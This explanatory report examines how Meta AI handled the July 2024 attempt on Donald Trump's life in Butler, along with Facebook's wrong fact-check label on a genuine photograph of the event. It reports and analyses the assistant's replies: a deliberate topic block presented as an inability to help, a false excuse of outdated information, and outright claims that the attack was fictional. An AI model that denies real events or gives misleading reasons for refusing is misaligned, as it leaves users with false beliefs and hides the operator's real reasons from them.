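# Meta AI's denial of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump

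## What happened in Butler, and which Meta systems were involved?

Meta AI is the chat assistant that Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds into its apps. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024, the assistant refused to discuss the attack and in some replies denied that it had happened. In the same weeks, Facebook put a fact-check label on an authentic photograph of Trump raising his fist just after the shots. Facebook uses these labels to mark posts whose content independent fact-checkers have rated false or altered. On 30 July, Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice-president for global policy, admitted both errors on the company's behalf in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* and denied that bias had caused either.

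### The shooting

Trump, then a former president about to become the Republican candidate, walked on stage at the Butler Farm Show grounds at 6:02 p.m. Eastern time. At 6:11 Thomas Matthew Crooks, aged 20, fired eight rounds from the roof of a neighbouring building. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Report of the Task Force on the Attempted Assassination* (2024), by a bipartisan task force that held forty-six interviews with officials, describes what followed. One bullet grazed Trump's right ear. Others killed Corey Comperatore, a former fire chief in the audience, and gravely wounded two other spectators, David Dutch and James Copenhaver. A local officer fired once at Crooks, and a Secret Service counter-sniper then shot him dead.

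Agents had covered Trump with their bodies. When they began to move him off the stage, he told them to wait, stood up, raised his fist and shouted "Fight!" to the crowd. Press photographers, including Evan Vucci of the Associated Press, caught the gesture.

The official inquiries agree on these facts. A year later Rand Paul, chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), gave the same time, number of shots and casualties. He described Trump as "shot in the head" while the House task force described a grazed ear, but both were referring to the same wound.

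The main facts also became public quickly. The Secret Service confirmed "an incident" at the rally and said that Trump was safe at 6:42 p.m., about half an hour after the shots, according to The Courier-Journal (2024) and Good Morning America. Jamie Stengle's *A timeline of how the attempted assassination of former President Trump unfolded* (2024) puts the statement at 6:50. At 7:24 the Associated Press reported, citing the county's district attorney, that the suspected gunman and one spectator were dead. The Secret Service released a fuller statement at 7:49, according to The Courier-Journal, or 8:49, according to the NPR chronology in Michigan Public's *Trump's close call* (2024). One of the two times is probably an hour off. Trump wrote on Truth Social at 8:42 that a bullet had gone through his skin. That day's Associated Press report, available as WTTW News' *A Minute by Minute Account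 of the Shooting at Donald Trump's Rally* (2024), already described an apparent assassination attempt, citing officials. The FBI named Crooks at 1:32 the next morning.

False accounts spread just as fast. Just over an hour after the shooting, an X user claimed that Trump had staged it and that the weapon was a BB gun. In *Claims that the attempted assassination of former President Donald Trump was staged*, Samantha Putterman (2024) collected several such posts for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found no credible report or official account to support them. A web search that evening could therefore return both official confirmation and outright denials. The gunman's name was unknown until early the next morning, and investigators still had no motive that day. But by 7:24 p.m., about 73 minutes after the shots, the district attorney had confirmed that a suspected gunman and a spectator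 were dead.

### Meta AI in July 2024

Meta introduced the assistant in September 2023 and relaunched it in April 2024 with Llama 3, then its newest large language model. According to the launch post, Meta's *Meet Your New Assistant* (2024), people could use it in the chats and search bars of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, in the Facebook feed, on a separate website and, in the United States, on Meta's camera glasses. Readers could ask the assistant about a post in their feed. Meta also tested letting it answer unprompted in Facebook groups when no person had replied within an hour. On 23 July, ten days after the shooting, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, claimed the assistant had "hundreds of millions" of users, according to Zee News' *Meta Expands AI Chatbot Capabilities With Support For 7 New Languages*, which reported that it was available in 22 countries.

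Meta AI was the default search tool across Meta's apps in the United States, according to The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024), for which reporters tested several assistants during the week after the rally. Someone who typed a question about Trump into the Facebook search bar could therefore get an answer from the assistant without having chosen to consult it. When a reporter for Fortune (2024) asked Meta AI in May how to search Facebook without it, it replied that users could not disable it there but could still press the search button to get ordinary results. A Meta spokesperson also said that users could still get ordinary results.

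It is less clear whether Meta meant people to use the assistant for news. When The Washington Post asked Meta about its approach to breaking news, the company referred the paper to blog posts that mentioned only other uses. But the assistant included news updates when asked what it was good for, and Meta had promised "real-time information from across the web" in its launch post, which a reasonable user could take to cover the day's events.

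That promise depended on outside search engines. Meta AI used Microsoft's Bing when it launched in 2023 and could also use Google from April 2024, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI uses Google and Bing algorithms for web searches*. Search Engine Land's *Meta AI adds Google Search results* reported that answers drawing on search results had a link marked "Sources" beneath them. In late May the Meta spokesperson credited "our search partnerships" for the real-time information, so the arrangement was in place about six weeks before Butler. People who asked about the shooting were therefore using a language model with a search engine attached, and each answer depended on whether the search engine was used.

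### From question to answer

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a large body of training text. That text ends at a date called the training cutoff. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, so its cutoff was earlier than that. The Butler shooting in July was therefore a fresh event for the model, meaning one after its cutoff, and the model on its own had no information about it.

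Live search is the usual remedy for outdated training text. The assistant sends a query to a search engine and passes the results to the model along with the user's question before the model writes its answer. Meta gave the example of friends planning a ski trip, who could ask in their Messenger chat for flights from New York to Colorado. Old training text is of little use for that because seats and fares change every day.

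Search routing is the automatic choice of whether to run a web search for a request. Search Engine Land's *Meta AI assistant uses Microsoft Bing Search results* reports that Jordi Ribas, who led engineering for Bing, said at the 2023 launch that Meta AI would query Bing automatically if a request needed fresh information. Routing could fail if the question "Was Trump shot?" goes to the model without a search, because the model then has only its older training text to work from.

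A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. In April 2024, for example, an entrepreneur was trying out Meta AI in WhatsApp when it accused him of plagiarism, based on a blog post for which it gave a formal citation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta's AI chatbot is coming to social media* reported that the post did not exist. Nothing in the form of the answer showed this, so a reader would have had to look for the post to find out.

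Companies also use topic blocks, which are rules that make an assistant give a stock reply on a chosen subject, whatever the model might otherwise have written. In July 2024, Google had one for its assistant, Gemini. When people asked about politics, Gemini replied with a sentence declining to discuss elections and political figures, and a link to Google's search engine. Kaplan wrote that Meta had programmed its assistant in a similar way for questions about the shooting.

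An output filter acts later, on text that the model has already produced. The Washington Post very likely saw one at work when it asked Meta AI about Trump's running mate. The assistant wrote an accurate answer naming J.D. Vance, but within moments a message replaced it, thanking the user for asking and linking to voting information. The Post could not see the software behind this, but a rule that stopped the question at the start would have left no correct answer to delete. Meta had acknowledged the general practice in April, when its spokesman Kevin McAlister told The Philadelphia Inquirer that users might see some responses replaced by a notice that the answer "wasn't useful and was removed".

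The user sees only the final output of this process. A refusal is a reply that declines to give information, and it may come from a topic block, an output filter or the model itself. A denial is a claim that a real event did not happen. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a denial may stop searching and be left with a false belief.

### The fact-checking programme

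The label on the photograph came from Meta's third-party fact-checking programme, which the company, then named Facebook, began in December 2016 with a group of news organisations that included PolitiFact. Katie Sanders and Catalanello (2025) described how the programme worked in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, quoting at length from Meta's published account. They worked for one of the ten American partners that had contracts with Meta, and they wrote in the week Meta announced the end of the programme in the United States, so they had a stake in how its merits were judged. Their description of the procedure agrees with Meta's.

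Meta first gathered posts that might be false, based on users' feedback, how fast a post was spreading and how people responded to it. During major news events, it also searched for keywords. The fact-checkers chose claims from these posts according to their own editorial standards, did their own reporting with documents and interviews, and published an article with a rating. Meta had exempted politicians' posts from the start.

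When a fact-checker rated a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people, added a warning label with a link to the fact-checker's article, and notified people who had shared the post or were about to. The post stayed up, and fact-checkers could not remove anything from Facebook. Users who thought a rating was wrong could appeal it or correct the post.

The programme began checking claims about the Butler shooting at once. On 14 July PolitiFact rated the claim that Trump had staged it "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating. Some of the posts that Putterman examined had come to PolitiFact through Meta's system for flagging possible misinformation.

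Sanders and Catalanello cited a study in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* which found that warning labels cut belief in false news by nearly 13 per cent and sharing of it by nearly 17 per cent, even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. The study concerned false stories, but if labels work in a similar way on true ones, a misplaced label makes an authentic picture less credible, while reduced distribution means that fewer people see it.

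Ten organisations could not inspect every copy of a false post, so Meta used software to find matching content and attach the existing fact-check to it. Someone had altered a photograph of Trump raising his fist so that the Secret Service agents around him seemed to smile. The altered version correctly received a label, but the software then wrongly applied that label to the real photograph.

### Two systems, two failures

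The label and the chatbot's replies came from different systems, although Meta described both as artificial intelligence. The labelling system compared images that people had posted with images that fact-checkers had already rated. In this case, the fact-checkers' original judgement was right. Meta AI's replies involved no fact-checker's rating. When a user asked a question, either a rule set by Meta or the language model determined the reply.

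Kaplan attributed the two errors to separate causes, and Meta had to correct them separately. It had to remove a label from a genuine photograph. It also changed the assistant's replies about the shooting, which Kaplan admitted it should have done sooner. When he published his statement, Meta was still working on the answers that denied the shooting.

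## What did Meta AI tell people about the shooting?

Journalists and users recorded four kinds of reply from Meta AI. Within hours of the shooting, it told some people that it had found nothing about an attempt on Trump's life. Two weeks later, over a few days at the end of July, it refused to discuss the attack with one user, told another it was fictional, and gave several journalists an accurate summary, so people who asked at about the same time could get opposite answers.

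Kaplan's statement of 30 July included no logs of the assistant's conversations. Outsiders know its replies from journalists' tests and from screenshots on X (formerly Twitter). The earliest screenshots are in *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt*, by DFRLab, a research lab that monitored social media in the days after the shooting. Cercone and Swann (2024) described two later screenshots for PolitiFact, then worked with a colleague to ask the assistant the same questions. Gizmodo's *Trump Supporters Say Big Tech Is Censoring News* quotes an exchange that the New York Post had published and one of its own. The Washington Post tested the assistant on the day of the shooting or soon after.

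| Date (2024) | Question | Reply | Kind | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 July | Not reported | Searched, but "didn't find anything about an assassination attempt on him today" | Empty search | X users, via DFRLab |
| Hours after the shooting | Not reported | Had nothing recent or credible about an attempt | Empty search, probably | The Washington Post |
| 28 July | "tell me about the assassination attempt on Trump" | "I can't assist with that" | Refusal | X user, via Cercone and Swann |
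| 28 July | Why is there detailed information on Harris's campaign but not on the attempt? | The attempt "is a fictional event" | Denial | X user, via Cercone and Swann |
| 29 July (published) | "Was the Trump assassination fictional?" | "There was no real assassination attempt on Donald Trump" | Denial | New York Post, via Gizmodo |
| About 29 July | "Was the Trump assassination attempt real?" | Accurate account of the shooting and the casualties | Correct summary | Gizmodo |
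| 29 and 30 July | The questions from the 28 July screenshots | Summary of the known details, for all three testers | Correct summary | Cercone and Swann |

### The first hours

Three X accounts posted screenshots of the earliest of these replies. Meta AI wrote that it had "tried to search for the latest information on Donald Trump" and had found nothing about an attempt that day. The exchange includes the word "today", so it took place on 13 July, or on 14 July if it was already past midnight where the user was. DFRLab describes the three screenshots as identical, so the accounts most likely copied a single conversation from one another or from a common source.

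In the table, an empty search is a reply in which the assistant reports looking for information and finding none. Such a reply describes only the search, so it can be true even though the event happened. Timing matters here, because a search at 6:20 p.m. might well have found no official account, while one an hour or so later could have found confirmed deaths. DFRLab doesn't give the time of day of the conversation, so readers can't tell whether the search failed or was made too early.

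The Washington Post's test is stronger evidence of a failure. Its reporters tried Meta AI "hours after" the shooting, and the assistant replied that it had nothing recent or credible about an attempt. Even if "hours" meant only two, the test took place after 8 p.m., when credible reports were already on the web. Meta AI either ran no search, missed those reports when it searched, or found them and did not use them.

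The Post paraphrased this reply and did not print its question, so the reply could have been a stock refusal reworded by a reporter. But "recent or credible" sounds more like a judgement on search results, so the table counts the reply as an empty search. The more exact figure of five hours in the Post's article comes from a test of ChatGPT.

Neither early reply seems to result from the topic block that Kaplan described, since an assistant under such a rule would have no reason to report on a search. Meta probably introduced the block after these conversations, although Kaplan gave no date.

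An empty search result could mislead a user almost as much as a denial. Anyone who had watched the rally on television would see at once that the assistant had failed, but a user who had only heard a rumour of the shooting, and who knew that Meta AI could search the web, could reasonably conclude that the rumour was false.

### The screenshots of 28 July

On 28 July an X user posted a conversation that began with a request to "tell me about the assassination attempt on Trump". Meta AI declined, adding that it did not always have the most up-to-date information. The user then asked about the presidential campaign of Kamala Harris, the vice-president, who had entered the race on 21 July after President Joe Biden withdrew. Meta AI gave a longer answer, with details of her announcement and platform.

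Meta AI's answer about Harris undermines its excuse for not discussing Trump. The assistant claimed its information was too old to cover the shooting, but it had information about her announcement, which came eight days later. Something else must have stopped it from answering, and a block on the topic fits well.

Meta AI had previously given a poor excuse for not answering a question. On 30 April, Zelly Martin, who studies media at the University of Texas at Austin, asked it in English who had won the 2020 presidential election. It replied that it was still improving its command of languages other than English. Širovnik (2024), who interviewed Martin for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, quotes the exchange. The assistant generates its reasons for not answering the same way it generates any other text, so users cannot rely on them to learn why they got no information.

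In the other screenshot that Cercone and Swann describe, a user asked Meta AI why there was "rich and structured information" about Harris's campaign but not about the attempt on Trump's life. Meta AI replied that the attempt was fictional, but the campaign was "a real and ongoing event".

The user's question took the attack for granted and asked about a gap in Meta AI's own answers, which Meta AI explained falsely. The wording suggests that the user had already asked about both subjects and had got a good answer on only one of them, much as in the conversation that ended in a refusal. If so, a refusal and a denial came within minutes of each other. Cercone and Swann do not report the earlier messages, which could have influenced the reply, since a chatbot normally takes the preceding conversation into account.

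### The New York Post, Gizmodo and PolitiFact

On Monday 29 July, the New York Post reported that it had asked Meta AI, "Was the Trump assassination fictional?" The chatbot replied that there had been no real attempt, and added a general warning that it sometimes made mistakes.

Gizmodo blamed the wording of the question. Trump survived, so an assistant that took the words literally could have been right to say that no assassination had taken place. But Meta AI wrote that there had been no real *attempt*, which is false however one reads the question. The 28 July denial is even harder to excuse this way, because that user wrote "assassination attempt".

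Gizmodo then asked Meta AI its own question, "Was the Trump assassination attempt real?", and got a good answer. Meta AI gave the date and the state, and wrote that Trump had been hit in the ear and had left hospital the same day. It also wrote that one audience member had been killed and two injured, and that the Secret Service had killed the gunman, Thomas Matthew Crooks. The House task force later reported the same casualties and gunman. Gizmodo does not date its test, but the article quotes a 29 July email from Meta and refers to other events of that day as recent.

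This comparison is too weak to show that Gizmodo's better question produced the better answer, although wording can affect what a language model writes. Gizmodo replaced "fictional" with "real" and added the word "attempt", and it presumably asked at a different time from the New York Post. Separating these influences would have required putting both questions to the assistant many times over the same few hours, but Gizmodo reports only one reply to each.

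PolitiFact's test controlled the wording better. On 29 and 30 July, three of its staff asked Meta AI the questions from the 28 July screenshots, which had led to a refusal and a denial. All three received a correct summary of what was then known about the attempt. Because the questions were the same, their wording cannot explain the change. Meta may have altered the assistant in the meantime, or the assistant may have been giving different users different answers all along.

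Meta's comments support both explanations. On 29 July, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that people had been seeing "incomplete, inconsistent, or out of date information" about the shooting. The spokesperson said Meta was putting in a fix and that some people might continue to see inaccurate replies until it was finished.

Meta AI was also unreliable on other news. More than a week after Harris announced her run for president, it told one of PolitiFact's three testers that she had not announced one that year. On 1 August, eleven days after Biden withdrew, Martin asked Meta AI for the current Democratic nominee, and it named Biden as the presumptive nominee. The 28 July screenshot shows Meta AI giving plenty of information about Harris and none about the attack, but not everyone saw that contrast. Two days later, a user could get a correct account of the shooting and a wrong answer about Harris.

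### Did the denials begin only when the refusals ended?

Some news reports put the replies in a simple order. According to Business Insider's *Meta's AI claimed the Trump assassination attempt didn't happen* (2024), the assistant refused to answer for weeks and sometimes denied the shooting only after Meta updated it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s AI blames hallucinations for the incorrect Trump rally response* gives much the same order and adds that Meta lifted the restriction after users noticed it.

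The dated replies do not fit this order well. Users posted both a refusal and a denial on 28 July. On 29 July, the New York Post published a denial it had received from Meta AI, Meta described its fix as unfinished, and PolitiFact's staff were beginning to receive correct summaries. Kaplan also wrote that the assistant "continued" to give incorrect answers in a small number of cases, which counts against a strict sequence.

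Business Insider could still be partly right. Meta did not say when the update began or how quickly it reached people. If the company started to release it on 28 July and some users got it before others, the person who received the refusal may have been using the old version and the person who received the denial the new one. Each user would then have seen denials only after getting the update, while other users were still seeing refusals. The screenshots cannot rule this out, because the published descriptions do not include the version of the assistant that produced each reply.

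The claim that the refusals lasted "for weeks" also depends heavily on Meta's account. None of these sources gives a dated reply about the shooting from between the first day or so and 28 July. Širovnik writes that X users criticised the assistant during those two weeks, but the posts she describes in detail carry no dates. In The Washington Post's test, Meta AI deleted its answer about Trump's running mate. This makes a restriction on political news plausible for the middle of July, but it does not establish how the assistant would have answered a question about Butler on, say, 20 July.

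### How common were the denials?

Nobody outside Meta can say what Meta AI generally told people about the shooting. If the identical early screenshots count as one conversation, the table covers nine replies: two empty searches, one refusal, two denials and four correct summaries. These nine can't be used to estimate how often Meta AI denied the shooting, because of how they became public.

Most users who posted screenshots were complaining about Meta. People who got a decent summary of the shooting had little reason to share it, so the screenshots greatly over-represent bad replies. Gizmodo and PolitiFact ran their tests after the complaints had spread and while Meta was working on a fix. Correct answers were probably more common by then than a week earlier, so these tests may under-represent bad replies.

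PolitiFact's test is the closest thing to a sample, because its staff chose the questions in advance and reported every tester's result. But three testers are too few to show how often Meta AI denied the shooting. Even if it had done so in half of all its replies on those days, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that three independent testers would see no denials.

Users can also crop or alter screenshots. This matters less than usual here because Kaplan admitted both the refusals and the denials. Even if one of the screenshots were forged, we would still know that Meta AI gave both kinds of reply.

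Kaplan said the wrong answers occurred in "a small number of cases" but gave no figure. That phrase is hard to interpret because Meta AI had so many users that an error affecting a small share of answers could still reach many people. As an illustration with hypothetical rates, if one in a thousand of 200 million users, the low end of Zuckerberg's claim, had asked about the shooting once, the assistant would have given 200,000 replies. If one per cent of those replies denied the attack, 2,000 people would have read that it had not happened.

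User complaints would not show the true number either, because a user who believed a denial would have had no reason to report it. Tim Harper, who works on elections at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told PolitiFact that it is hard to say how often chatbots hallucinate and that ordinary people can have trouble noticing when they do.

Meta could have answered the question by counting how many people asked about the shooting each day from 13 July and how many got each kind of reply. A month after the attack, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Zuckerberg. According to the committee's *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024), he requested internal policies and other documents on how Meta designs, reviews, manages and updates the chatbot. The announcement includes no explicit request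 for conversation logs or a count of the denials.

### How far the screenshots spread

By the time DFRLab published its study on 23 August, the three posts with the empty search had together drawn more than 175,000 views, 4,000 likes, 1,600 shares and 200 comments. Nearly all of this went to one account, @rahulroushan.

Širovnik found another screenshot, with more than 75,000 views, in which Meta AI answered a question about the assassination attempt but left out the recent attack. She also quotes a post, from an account she does not name, that complained of a cover-up "in real time". It had 11,000 shares and 2.7 million views, roughly fifteen times as many views as the three early posts combined. Tech Edition reproduces a 28 July post with almost the same wording by Libs of TikTok, a conservative account with millions of followers, so the two are very probably the same post. It complained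 that Meta AI would not give any details, so the most widely seen of these posts was about a refusal.

View counts measure how many times X displayed a post, not how many people Meta AI misinformed. Someone who saw the Libs of TikTok post learned from it that an attempt had happened and that Meta's assistant would not discuss it. The people at risk of a false belief were those who asked Meta AI about the shooting themselves and received a denial, and there is no public count of them.

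The exchange also changed as others repeated it. Comer's letter quoted the denial published by the New York Post and kept close to the paper's question, which was whether the assassination was "fictional". The Washington Examiner's *House Oversight Committee investigating Google and Facebook for possible ‘censorship’* reported on the letter, but said the chatbot gave this answer when asked if the assassination *attempt* was *real*. The article therefore paired the reply to the Post with almost the same question that Gizmodo had asked, which Meta AI had answered correctly. Neither the letter nor the article added evidence of a denial, since both repeated the single exchange that the Post had published on 29 July.

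## What did Meta say went wrong, and does the explanation hold?

In his statement of 30 July, Kaplan wrote that Meta had deliberately stopped Meta AI from discussing the shooting. That accounts well for the refusals. He attributed the denials to hallucination, but this only names the problem, and he did not explain how the denials came about.

Kaplan said that language models answer from their training data and so can have trouble with later events. Public information about the shooting was confused at first and included false claims that it had not happened, so, he said, Meta had its assistant give a generic reply instead of risking wrong answers. He said the company had since updated the replies and should have done so sooner. He also said that in a small number of cases the assistant had continued to give wrong answers, including denials that the shooting had happened, and he described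 such errors as a problem for the whole industry.

Meta's spokesperson had been vaguer in an email to Gizmodo the day before. In the passage Gizmodo printed, the spokesperson promised "more up-to-date responses" but did not mention a deliberate block, so readers would have thought the assistant was just out of date.

### Which model was answering?

Meta AI ran on Llama 3 at the time of the shooting and on its successor, Llama 3.1, by the time of the 28 July screenshots. Engadget's *Llama 3.1 is Meta's latest salvo in the battle for AI dominance* reported which apps used which version from 23 July. Meta's model card for Llama 3 describes the models' training and intended uses, and Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* does the same for the later family. "8B" means 8 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

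| Model | Released | Training cutoff | Use in Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18 April 2024 | March 2023 | Unknown |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | December 2023 | Probably the main model until 23 July |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 July 2024 | December 2023 | Facebook, Messenger and Instagram |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | December 2023 | Optional on WhatsApp and the Meta AI website |

The entry for Llama 3 70B is an inference. Meta said in its April launch post that the assistant ran on the company's most powerful language model, and the 70B version was the largest it had released by then.

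MSPoweruser's *Meta AI says Trump's attempted assassination didn't happen. Then, it blames hallucination* named only Llama 3.1 and its December 2023 cutoff. That is probably right for the denials of late July, but Llama 3.1 came out ten days after the shooting, so it cannot have produced the empty searches of the first hours. The change of model added no information about the shooting, because even the newest training text predated it by more than six months.

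The December 2023 date applies to pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Meta gives no end date for the examples it used afterwards to turn the model into a chat assistant. These were public collections of instructions and more than 25 million synthetic examples, and they are unlikely to have included news of a shooting ten days before the model's release.

Both model cards describe the models as static, meaning they do not take in new information once training ends. When Meta (2024) announced the move to Llama 3.1, it promised to update Meta AI every two weeks. Such updates could change the software around the model or replace the model, but they would not have kept the model up to date with the news.

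### Were old training data and early confusion to blame?

Kaplan was right that the model had no information of its own about Butler, which explains why it could not describe the attack from memory. But this does not explain why the assistant replied that the attack had never happened, because a model without information can also reply that it has none.

The cutoff also doesn't explain the detailed answer Meta AI gave on 28 July about Harris's campaign, since she entered the race nearly seven months after the model's training data ended. The details must have come from outside the model, most likely from live search, though Meta could also have supplied a prepared text about the candidates.

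Kaplan did not mention the assistant's search engines, which is the largest gap in his account. The cutoff did not prevent searching. According to Notebookcheck, Llama 3.1 405B could collect recent information through another search engine, Brave Search.

In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta tells developers to build the model into a larger system with whatever safeguards it needs, and holds them responsible for connecting it to outside tools. Meta was itself the developer of Meta AI, so by its own advice it should have expected the model to be out of date and designed the assistant to account for that.

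The confusion Kaplan described was real on the evening of 13 July, but officials had confirmed the deaths and named the gunman by the next morning. Caution about conflicting reports could justify a block for a day or two, but by 28 July the attack was fifteen days old and its main facts were no longer in doubt.

False posts are unlikely to have caused the known denials directly. Meta AI might have repeated a claim that the attack was a hoax if it had found one in a web search, but a search in late July would have found two weeks of detailed news coverage. The correct answer Meta AI gave Gizmodo on about 29 July included the casualties and the gunman's full name, so the assistant could access accurate information.

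### Does the topic block explain the refusals?

The topic block is the best-supported part of Kaplan's account. He described a generic reply in which the assistant said it could not provide any information, and the refusal of 28 July fits that description. But the generic reply was misleading because it suggested that the assistant was unable to help, when Meta had chosen to block the topic.

News outlets disagreed about when and why Meta introduced the block. Engadget's *Meta explains why its AI claimed Trump's assassination attempt didn't happen* took Kaplan to be describing a general practice of not answering questions about events right after they happen. But Kaplan wrote only about this event, and a standing rule for breaking news should have prevented the empty searches of the first hours.

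Futurism reported that Meta silenced the chatbot after "an onslaught of criticism", whereas Kaplan said Meta acted to prevent wrong answers. Futurism's account also fits poorly with the complaints of late July. The most widely seen of them was about a refusal, so the block must already have been in place. Futurism could be partly right if the empty searches posted on the first day prompted the block. Meta has not said when the block began, so nobody outside the company can check.

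Kaplan conceded that Meta had acted too slowly but did not say why. The company may have forgotten the block, argued internally about lifting it, or had trouble getting reliable answers without it. These would be different failings, and the last would mean that Meta already knew its assistant could not handle the subject.

### What does "hallucination" explain?

Calling the denials hallucinations only repeats that the model produced something false. It rules out the possibility that Meta wrote the denials itself as stock replies, but it doesn't explain why the model produced them.

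Engadget offered two general causes that do not easily fit this case: inaccurate training data and difficulty making sense of several sources at once. The training data ended before the shooting, so it could not have been inaccurate about it. The assistant could have had difficulty with several sources only if it had searched for them, and Meta has not said whether it did.

Futurism called "hallucination" a "responsibility-dodging" synonym for bullshitting, and complained that AI companies had long used it to excuse false output. The complaint is fair about Kaplan's wording, since he moved straight from Meta AI's denials to a problem of the whole industry. But Futurism went too far in calling the output lies, because a lie requires an intention to deceive and the recorded replies show no evidence of one.

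The Decoder's *Chatbots continue to fail as reliable sources, this time it's Meta's turn* argued, more damagingly, that such errors are an inherent feature of language models. It quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, who said that a hallucination looks like a bug but is "just the LLM doing what it always does". On this view, the model generates true and false sentences by the same process, and people call a sentence a hallucination only when they notice that it is false. If so, Meta could not treat the denials as a surprise, because it had put a system known to produce false statements into the search bars of its apps.

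Kaplan's claim that hallucination is an industry-wide problem is true. Futurism reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called hallucination a possible "inherent feature" of these models, and that Apple's Tim Cook would not promise complete accuracy. But a weakness common to all language models cannot explain why Meta AI had current information on Harris yet denied the attack on Trump. That difference must have come from something particular to Meta's assistant or to the questions people asked it.

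### How could a denial have reached a user?

A user could receive a denial only if the question got past the topic block, or arrived when no block was in force, and the model then answered without properly using accurate news reports. Some possible explanations concern only one of these two conditions, so more than one explanation may be true.

Meta may have made the block too narrow. The user who got a refusal had asked plainly about the assassination attempt. The two known denials followed odder questions, one asking why the assistant had more information on Harris's campaign than on the attempt and the other asking whether the assassination was "fictional". A rule designed to recognise plain requests could have missed both. The block cannot have covered every message mentioning Trump and an assassination, because it would then have caught them. Meta may also have written the block as a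 standing instruction to the model, and models do not follow instructions perfectly.

Live search may have been off for this subject, or the system that decides when to search may have failed to start it. Meta could have turned search off when it introduced the block, to keep unreliable early reports out of the answers. The model would then have answered any question that got past the block using only its old training text. The system could also have failed to start a search for particular questions. A question containing the word "fictional", for example, resembles one about a novel, for which an assistant might not look up the news.

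Meta has not said whether the model itself decided when to search. If it did, some mistakes were likely. Llama 3.1 70B's model card reports a score of 90 per cent on API-Bank, a test of how well models use outside software. The test does not measure whether a model recognises a question about recent news, so the score does not indicate how often Meta AI failed to search.

After Meta lifted the block, the model may have answered without search results. If Meta lifted it before search worked properly for the subject, users would have started getting denials instead of refusals. Both known denials date from the days when Meta was changing the replies, but this is weak evidence because earlier denials could have gone unrecorded.

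The switch to Llama 3.1 on 23 July is another possible explanation for why Meta AI began answering questions about the shooting. If Meta had written the block as an instruction for Llama 3, the new model may have followed it less reliably. Meta also reported that it had put great emphasis on how Llama 3.1 handled refusals of harmless questions. This presumably means that it trained the model to refuse fewer of them, so Llama 3.1 could have answered where its predecessor would have declined. This is speculation, but it fits the dates as well as the lifting of the block does.

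The denials most probably came from a model answering without search results. By late July a working search would have returned plenty of accurate reports, and a model that received them would have been unlikely to write that the attack was fictional. A gap in the block on questions about the shooting, or the block's removal, explains only how those questions reached the model.

### What evidence would settle it?

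Meta could use its logs to test these explanations. For each denial, it would need to check when the user asked, which model answered, whether the block was active and whether a search ran. If a search had returned accurate reports, the fault would lie in how the model used them. If no search had run, Meta would need to find out whether it had switched search off or the system had failed to route the question to it. Denials from mid-July would show that lifting the block was not the only cause.

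The original conversations would help as well. Answers that drew on search results normally had a "Sources" link beneath them, so a complete screenshot of a denial with that link would be strong evidence against the idea that the model answered without searching. To test whether the block missed some questions, someone would have had to give the same version of the assistant a plain request and an odd question many times within a few hours. That test is no longer possible because Meta has since changed the assistant.

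Outsiders can still test the model alone, since Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1. A researcher could ask the 70B version the New York Post's question a thousand times, with search disconnected, and count the denials. A high count would show that the model alone could have produced the reply. It would not prove that it did so in July 2024, because Meta AI also had instructions and settings that Meta kept private. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a guide to a downloadable version of the largest model, warned users that Meta's website did not specify how it prompted the model or how much randomness it allowed in the answers, both of which can change what a model writes.

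### How candid was Meta?

In his statement, two days after the screenshots of 28 July, Kaplan admitted more than he had to. Trump's supporters were accusing Meta of hiding the shooting, and he confirmed that the company had told its assistant not to discuss it. He could have kept to the spokesperson's explanation about outdated information, which would have been hard for outsiders to disprove. He also admitted the delay and acknowledged that Meta was still working on the denials, rather than waiting until it had finished.

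Kaplan's statement contains no apology, although MSPoweruser reported that he had apologised. He called the two errors "unfortunate" and wrote that Meta's systems had been working to protect "the importance and gravity of this event". That cannot describe a reply that called the shooting fictional, though it can describe a decision to stay silent about the shooting until the facts were clear.

Kaplan was most open about the refusals, which Meta could defend as caution, and least informative about the denials, which it could not. He left out four facts that anyone would need in order to check his account:

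- **The dates of the block.** Kaplan did not say when Meta introduced it or when it ended, so the length of the delay he admitted is unknown.
- **How the block worked.** He wrote that Meta "programmed" the assistant not to answer. This could mean a list of words, separate software that sorted questions by subject, or an instruction to the model.
- **The number of wrong replies.** He gave no figure for the "small number of cases", and no total to compare it with.
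- **The use of live search.** He did not say whether the assistant searched the web before it denied the attack, or whether Meta had turned search off for the subject.

Two weeks later, Comer wanted to know on behalf of the House Oversight Committee whether companies had suppressed or changed information because of technical error, a policy meant to ensure safety, or intent to mislead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Comer Seeks Google, Meta Info Tied to Trump Rally Shooting* (2024). Kaplan had in effect already attributed the refusals to a safety policy and the denials to technical error. The committee would need Meta's records of the block to verify the first claim and the search logs to verify the second.

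## Why would an assistant deny an event instead of saying it does not know?

Meta AI probably got the attack on Trump wrong because it did not run a search, but that does not explain why it called the attack fictional instead of saying it had no information. The explanation depends on how a model responds to a gap in its training text, and on how companies train and grade models before releasing them.

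### Where an answer can go wrong

To answer a question about a recent event, an assistant with live search decides whether to search, runs the search, combines the results with what the model learned in training, and writes a reply. A denial can start at any of these steps.

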